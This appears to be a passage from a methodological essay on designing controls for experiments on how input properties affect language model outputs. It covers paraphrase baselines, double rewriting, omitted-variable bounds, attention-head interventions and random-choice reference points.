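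Even when the inputs match, the results may not be comparable if some calls to the model fail. In the same experiments, about 35% of the calls to Claude failed at 20,000 tokens, and the failure rate rose steeply with length. The analysis uses only the calls that succeeded. If calls fail more often for some questions than for others, the mix of questions changes with length, and comparisons between lengths partly reflect that change.

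When the inputs already exist, an experimenter can control for an accidental difference, such as length, by comparing only pairs that are similar in that respect. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares patient histories that a model wrote with and without a psychological account of the case. When the comparison included only pairs that differed by 100 words or fewer, the effect on the patient's sense of threat fell from 0.27 standard deviations to 0.03, so length had produced most of it. Length had produced little of the effect on harmful coping strategies, which was still 0.72 standard deviations.

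Matching fails when the construction ties two properties together. In *MWE-ECL* (2026), a clue at the start of the prompt settles the meaning of an ambiguous phrase at the end, with neutral filler between them. Adding filler lengthens the text and moves the clue further from the phrase, so the main experiment can't separate the effects of length and distance.

Yang and colleagues compared two edits of matched size on 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence in each question instead. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

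In their main experiments, the paraphrase changes about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. This matters, because one model's rate of changed answers on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%. For each prompt *i* they then compute

Δᵢ = *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ′) − *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ″),

where *p*ᵢ is the set of answer probabilities for the original, *p*ᵢ′ for the targeted edit and *p*ᵢ″ for the paraphrase, and *d* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The targeted property has a demonstrable effect only if the average Δ is reliably above zero.

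They applied the test, along with versions based on other measures, to an earlier study of medical advice that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, all for exaggeratedly expressive language in the smaller of two Llama models. Resampling the model's answers to an unchanged prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit had a larger effect than resampling, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

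A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues ran two checks. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, far more than after a paraphrase. When they made the patient a year older and asked the same question, four of five measures showed no effect and the fifth was borderline. The method also detected gender bias in Qwen3-32B. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the model's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, too little to change many answers.

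The null results are weaker than they look, though. The medical advice experiment used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can itself change the meaning, so a targeted edit needs a larger effect to stand out. The effects may still exist, and Yang and colleagues accordingly say that they are indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing.

The same comparison would improve most of the experiments in the table. Replacing the honey passage with random words might shift the probability of "Europe" by 0.04, as in the invented figures. If replacing it with a reworded honey passage shifts the probability by the same amount, the 0.04 is not evidence about the effect of consistency.

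A single random control has a similar weakness, because any particular string has quirks. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), an experiment on prompts that give familiar words new meanings, averages over six neutral words per item, such as "object" and "label", after screening them for weak meaning in that context. If the quirks of single controls shift the result with a standard deviation of 0.06, averaging six reduces this to about 0.02. Averaging doesn't remove quirks that all the controls share. For example, six lists of dictionary words all lack grammar and contain rarer words than ordinary prose does. Addressing shared quirks requires different kinds of controls, like the five that Adarsh and colleagues used.

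Shuffling a passage makes it look strange as well as incoherent. A full two-by-two design, with scrambled relevant text as the fourth condition, helps control for this. If the strangeness worsens predictions by the same amount in relevant and irrelevant passages, it cancels out of the interaction between relevance and order, but not out of the effect of order within relevant or irrelevant passages. However, each added property doubles the number of conditions. Crossing relevance, order, overlap, length and fluency would take 32 kinds of text, some of which could hardly exist.

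### Rewriting a text twice

Experimenters now often have a language model edit the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to cancel the errors this introduces. It studies reward models, which score replies and whose scores are used to train other language models. To find out whether a reward model favours positive film reviews, one can ask GPT-4o to turn each positive review into a negative one and change nothing else. But GPT-4o makes other changes too, and it nearly always corrects typos.

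Let *R* be the reward and Re(*y*, *w*) a rewrite of text *y* that gives it the property (*w* = 1) or takes it away (*w* = 0). The error of a rewrite is

*ε* = *R*(Re(*y*, *w*)) − *R*(*y*(*w*)),

where *y*(*w*) is the perfect version, which differs from *y* in that property alone. Nobody has the perfect version, so nobody can measure the error directly. Reber and colleagues instead rewrite the rewrite back again, and compare the two rewrites with each other. For a text that has the property, the estimated effect is

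*δ* = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)),

and for a text that lacks it,

*δ* = *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

The average of *δ* over all the texts estimates the effect of the property. *δ* does not depend on the original text. The two texts it compares have both been through the rewriter, which has corrected the typos in both.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that should not matter, whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these begins "It wsa great to see", and the reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite begins "It was great", still without typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a penalty for beginning with a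 vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Across all the reviews, the estimate from the first comparison moved further from zero as more typos were added, while the estimate from the second stayed close to zero.

The proof that this works assumes that the accidental changes come from the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is as likely to correct typos when it adds the property as when it removes it. It also assumes that these changes contribute additively to the reward, without interacting with the property.

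Both are doubtful for relevance. The rewriter deletes facts to make a passage about Greece irrelevant, but has to supply them from memory to make it relevant again, so the two rewrites probably introduce different errors. Making a passage relevant to a question also tends to add the question's words, while the reverse removes them, so word overlap with the question would not cancel. Double rewriting looks better suited to tone or style. In the experiments on contradicting evidence, some passages were edited originals and others were a model's own prose. Double rewriting could at least remove that problem, because both texts in the comparison would come from the same rewriter.

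### Bounding what nobody measured

However careful the experimenter is, some properties will go unmeasured. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) presents a way to work out how much these could bias an estimated effect. The method applies to collections of texts, some with a property of interest and some without. The isolated effect is the effect of that property when the rest of the language has the same distribution in both groups.

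No one can record everything about the rest of the language, so they use a summary, such as counts of certain kinds of words or a list of numbers from a language model. They estimate the effect after adjusting for the summary. The error from whatever the summary leaves out obeys

|estimate − true effect| ≤ *σ* *ν* *C*_Y *C*_D.

*σ* is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the property and the summary. *ν* is the typical size of the weights that make the two groups comparable, and it grows when some kinds of text nearly always have the property or nearly always lack it. The researcher can estimate *σ* and *ν* from the data, but has to choose *C*_Y and *C*_D because the data can't determine them. They express how much the omitted properties would add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights, respectively.

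Suppose the estimated effect of relevance is 0.30, *σ* is 0.25 and *ν* is 2. If *C*_Y and *C*_D are both 0.5, the error is at most 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the true effect lies between 0.175 and 0.425. Lin and colleagues call |estimate|/(*σν*) the robustness value. It is 0.6 in this example, so the true effect must be positive if *C*_Y times *C*_D is below 0.6.

To choose sensible values, they leave out a property they measured and see how much explanatory power is lost. They tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial supplied the true difference. The lower bound on the estimate moved towards zero but did not reach it, both when they left out word categories such as exercise and in a harsher test that masked drug names and body weights in the posts. Ordinary statistical uncertainty was a bigger problem, since every confidence interval included zero.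 An experimenter studying relevance could leave out word overlap in the same way, then ask whether any unmeasured property is likely to matter more.

A richer summary usually makes *σ* smaller but *ν* larger, because the added detail often reveals which group a text belongs to. This problem is extreme in constructed inputs. If every relevant passage contains the question's words and no irrelevant passage does, the summary identifies the group exactly, so the weights, and therefore the bound, become infinite. Later adjustment cannot fix such a design. It needs at least some passages that are relevant without containing the question's words, or that contain them without being relevant, such as the random texts with inserted queries.

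The outcomes in this work are human responses, such as votes for helpful reviews. Applying the bound to a model's answers appears to be a modest extension. In a study of human readers, different people read different texts, whereas an experimenter can give every text to the same model.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

None of these remedies makes a random string resemble the text that models learned from, and the more cleanly a control isolates an effect, the less it looks like what a user would type. Zhang and colleagues chose invented words as the cleanest way to isolate the effect of irrelevant text, and say they did not intend the words to be fully natural.

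Strange text can also stop models from doing things they can do with ordinary text. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand sentence patterns, such as the one that conveys giving something to someone. Scores fell markedly on every pattern when invented words replaced the nouns and verbs. An experimenter who tested only sentences with invented words would have underestimated the models.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) extends its bounds to models tested on one kind of text and used on another. One assumption is that any text that can occur in the new setting had some chance of occurring in the old one. An ordinary web page has no chance of occurring in an experiment made up of random letters, so no reweighting of that experiment's results can give a result for web pages. Web pages have to be tested too, as Zhang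 and colleagues did. Their two kinds of filler affected some of the same questions but far from all.

Effects also differ between models, so the *β*s in the formula depend on the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the same filler hurt performance on different questions in different models.

When properties interact, the effect of one depends on the level at which the others are held constant. In the invented example with word overlap, the effect of relevance is 0.28 or 0.33 depending on that level, so an experimenter should report both.

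### A cause in the input is not a mechanism

Even a perfect contrast only identifies what in the input made the difference. It leaves open what the model did with it. When "Computers are useful" lowers the score of "Berlin", the obvious explanation is that the model copies words like "computers" forward and they crowd out the answer. Kukreja and colleagues looked inside five models and found something else. Certain attention heads do carry the irrelevant words forward, but their support for the right answer falls mainly because they contribute less from the question itself. A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide, so attention to the added sentence comes at the expense of the question. (Their measure of a head's contribution is not itself an intervention, which leaves some room for doubt.)

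They also intervened on heads in the middle layers. Restoring these heads' outputs at the last token to what they were without the irrelevant text recovered between 41% and 90% of the lost score. Stopping the same heads from reading the irrelevant text at the last token recovered very little, so the text had apparently affected them indirectly. Comparing passages about computers with random words would not reveal this, however many were compared.

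Stated confidence raises the same problem. A model might work out how sure it is only when asked, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Either would produce the same numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) separates the two accounts by intervening inside Gemma-3-27B. Changing the activation at the line break right after the answer, before the model states a number, raised or lowered its confidence. Blocking the final token's attention to that line break changed about 21% of responses, while blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model seems to store its assessment at the line break and retrieve it from there.

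In the experiments where an irrelevant passage lowered stated confidence, the passage may have changed the assessment that the model stored, or it may have changed how the model turned that assessment into a number. Only the first would mean that the model had become less sure of its answer. Finding information about the assessment with a probe would not show which change occurred, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

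One reply is that many decisions don't depend on the mechanism. If unrelated documents lower a system's accuracy, its developer can filter them out without knowing which attention heads are responsible. Reber and colleagues tested reward models without examining their internals, including one designed to correct an earlier model's bias towards long replies. They estimated that it had improved less than a plain comparison of scores suggested, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

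The reply is correct but incomplete. Knowing the mechanism helps most with repairs and untested cases. Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten attention heads per model from attending to the added text. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, while mostly preserving the benefit of helpful text. Filtering the input can't do this when no one knows in advance which text is helpful.

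### What random choice would score

Inferring the cause of a model's output from its behaviour also requires a reference point to compare that output with. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), seven small open models played a signalling game. The model knows a pair of objects hidden from a listener and must indicate the pair by choosing one description from a fixed menu. For a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" is the best description. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but better distinguishes the pair from the others the listener has to consider.

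Huynh scored each model's choices in three ways, for a total of 21 results. In all 21, the choice depended on the pair. When the menu changed order, models picked the same option more often than their general preferences among the options would explain. Many evaluations treat this kind of consistency as evidence that a model is doing the task.

He then compared the choices with random ones. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the option that best identifies the pair, always choosing the best description scores 0.691 and choosing at random scores 0.459. Eight of the 21 results were indistinguishable from random choice, and five were worse than random at describing the pair. One model had the third-highest consistency of all 21 results but scored only 0.022 above random. With 125 items, the margins of error are about 0.06 either way, so these models may still do slightly better than chance.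 They are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do much better. The argument would hold even if they did, because a model can respond reliably to an input feature unrelated to the task.

Most experiments with constructed inputs include a control with random input, but they need a comparison with random output just as much. Suppose the question about Greece offers seven continents, so random choice gives "Europe" a probability of 0.14. One context lowers the model's probability for "Europe" from 0.50 to 0.14, and another lowers it to 0.05. The first result is what one would expect if the context had removed whatever the model knew, but the second context must have pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Without the figure for random choice, the two results would look like the same effect at different strengths.
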